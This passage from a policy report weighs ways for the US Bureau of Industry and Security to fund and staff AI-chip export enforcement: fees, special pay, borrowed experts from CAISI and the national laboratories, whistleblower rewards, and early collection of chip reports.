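Congress would have to lift the ban on application fees before BIS could charge them. It would also have to let BIS keep the money, because agencies must normally pass fees to the Treasury. The State Department's office for military exports already keeps its fees and charges companies a yearly registration fee that starts at $3,000.

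Some people object that an agency funded by exporters may become too eager to please them. BIS could charge the same fee whether it approves or denies an application, so that it would not earn more by approving a sale, and Congress could still set the total BIS may spend. A stronger objection is that applicants would pay for decisions that political appointees might still delay. Congress could require BIS to refund the fee if it missed the legal deadline.

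### Special pay and borrowed experts

BIS can already use faster hiring procedures for some AI jobs, but it cannot offer salaries that compete with those of chip companies. Federal law lets agencies pay up to about $250,000 for a limited number of critical positions if the personnel and budget offices agree. Raising the pay of ten engineers by $50,000 each would cost $500,000 a year before benefits, about 0.2 percent of the bureau's 2026 budget.

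Even with the extra pay, specialists would earn far less than Nvidia pays, and colleagues on ordinary salaries might resent the difference. But BIS needs only a handful of specialists. If the extra pay kept ten people for two more years, BIS would not have to train ten replacements in the middle of difficult cases.

Borrowing experts would probably be faster than hiring them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies take staff from most of the Energy Department's national laboratories for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. Many laboratory scientists already have security clearances, although BIS might still need time to arrange access to its systems. The earlier estimate for the February licensing deadline was 20 full-time people for ten weeks, and temporary loans suit such a short peak better than permanent hiring.

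The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like BIS, it belongs to the Commerce Department, so the department can lend CAISI staff to BIS without a new law. CAISI has evaluated models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Three or four of its experts could check all the reports that BIS expected under its 2024 proposal on training runs.

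But CAISI has its own work to do and depends partly on AI companies voluntarily sharing models with it. A company may share less if it thinks the same people will help BIS investigate it. BIS could limit this risk by asking CAISI to review calculations without the company's name on them, or by relying on the laboratories instead for enforcement cases.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Insiders can supply facts that compute reports leave out. An employee of a Malaysian data center may know who really uses the chips, and an employee of a chip seller may have emails showing that the seller's managers also knew. According to the legal website Lawfare, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew about a violation, although the law does not always require such evidence.

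Lawfare also reports that investigators learned about the TSMC chips in Huawei's processor after an independent research firm, TechInsights, examined the processor and told TSMC, which then reported the matter to US authorities. By then, millions of chips had reached China. A reward might have persuaded someone inside one of the companies to come forward sooner.

On 10 July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved an amendment by Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich that urged BIS to create a reward program for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*. The amendment asked Commerce to report on how the program would work and what it would cost, and encouraged BIS to assign people to investigate credible tips, but it did not create the program.

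A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would create one. Rounds and Senator Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Before it passed, Rounds replaced its entire text, according to the Congressional Record (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate bill was still pending in the House in June. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

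Under the Senate bill, an informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected because of the tip, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). For a penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million BIS penalty, the award would be about $25 million to $76 million.

IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, an issue brief from an AI policy think tank, argues that the program would probably pay for itself because penalties would fund the rewards. The bill is modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reward program, which IAPS credits with helping to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. That record is encouraging, but the SEC regulates companies with large assets in the United States, whereas BIS often could not collect anything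 from a foreign smuggler.

If a tip led BIS to put a cloud company on the Entity List, the informant would apparently receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share. Congress could fix that by allowing a fixed payment for tips that lead to a listing or a seizure. The reward program would work better against American sellers that ignore warning signs, since BIS can fine them.

Rewards would also bring in more tips to screen. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and two people sent more than half of them. If BIS received only 500 tips a year and forwarded them all, its agents' leads would increase by about 18 percent. If analysts instead spent two hours on each tip and forwarded the best 50, the screening would take 1,000 hours and leads would increase by under 2 percent. The program therefore needs its own screening staff from the start.

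### Collecting reports before BIS can read them

BIS started to require monthly chip reports before Congress had provided money to read them. One argument for requiring reports this early is that a company takes a greater risk when it puts a false figure in writing than when nobody asks, because it can't be sure that BIS will leave the report unread.

The reports would also preserve evidence. If BIS built a capable team by the end of 2028, it would still have about three years to seek a civil penalty over a shipment from December 2026. Analysts would have two years of data on ordinary shipments to compare with suspicious ones. BIS would also know how many reports to expect when it next asked Congress for staff, so it would be less likely to repeat its mistake with the tariff requests.

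The strongest argument against collecting reports early is that they could be stolen. A single report of 2,000 chips in Malaysia is not very sensitive, but several years of reports would show a thief or a foreign intelligence service where American-owned AI chips are in five countries. The simulated attacks on the bureau's networks make this a realistic concern. BIS could keep the reports on a separate network and delete them when they were no longer useful. Those precautions might be enough for shipment data, but it makes sense to leave details of how developers protect their model weights with the companies until the bureau's defenses improve.

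Unread reports can also create false confidence. Members of Congress may assume that somebody is tracking the chips and see less need for other checks. A seller that has filed for a year without hearing from BIS may argue in a later case that the bureau knew about its shipments and raised no objection. BIS could weaken this argument by stating on the form that receiving a report does not mean BIS has approved the transaction.

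The cost to companies depends on the kind of report. If 200 sellers each spent ten hours a month on chip reports, the total would be 24,000 hours a year, or $2.4 million at $100 an hour. That is less than the price of 70 chips at $35,000 each. Verifying a million cloud customers at 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, most of it spent on customers who rent too little computing power to matter. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) warns that BIS is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the compliance burden manageable.

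The case for collecting reports early is therefore fairly good for the monthly chip reports, which are cheap to produce and stay useful for years, but much weaker for a broad duty to report cloud customers. Congress could limit the risk of false confidence by requiring BIS to publish how many chip reports it received each quarter, how many a person opened and how many led to a question.
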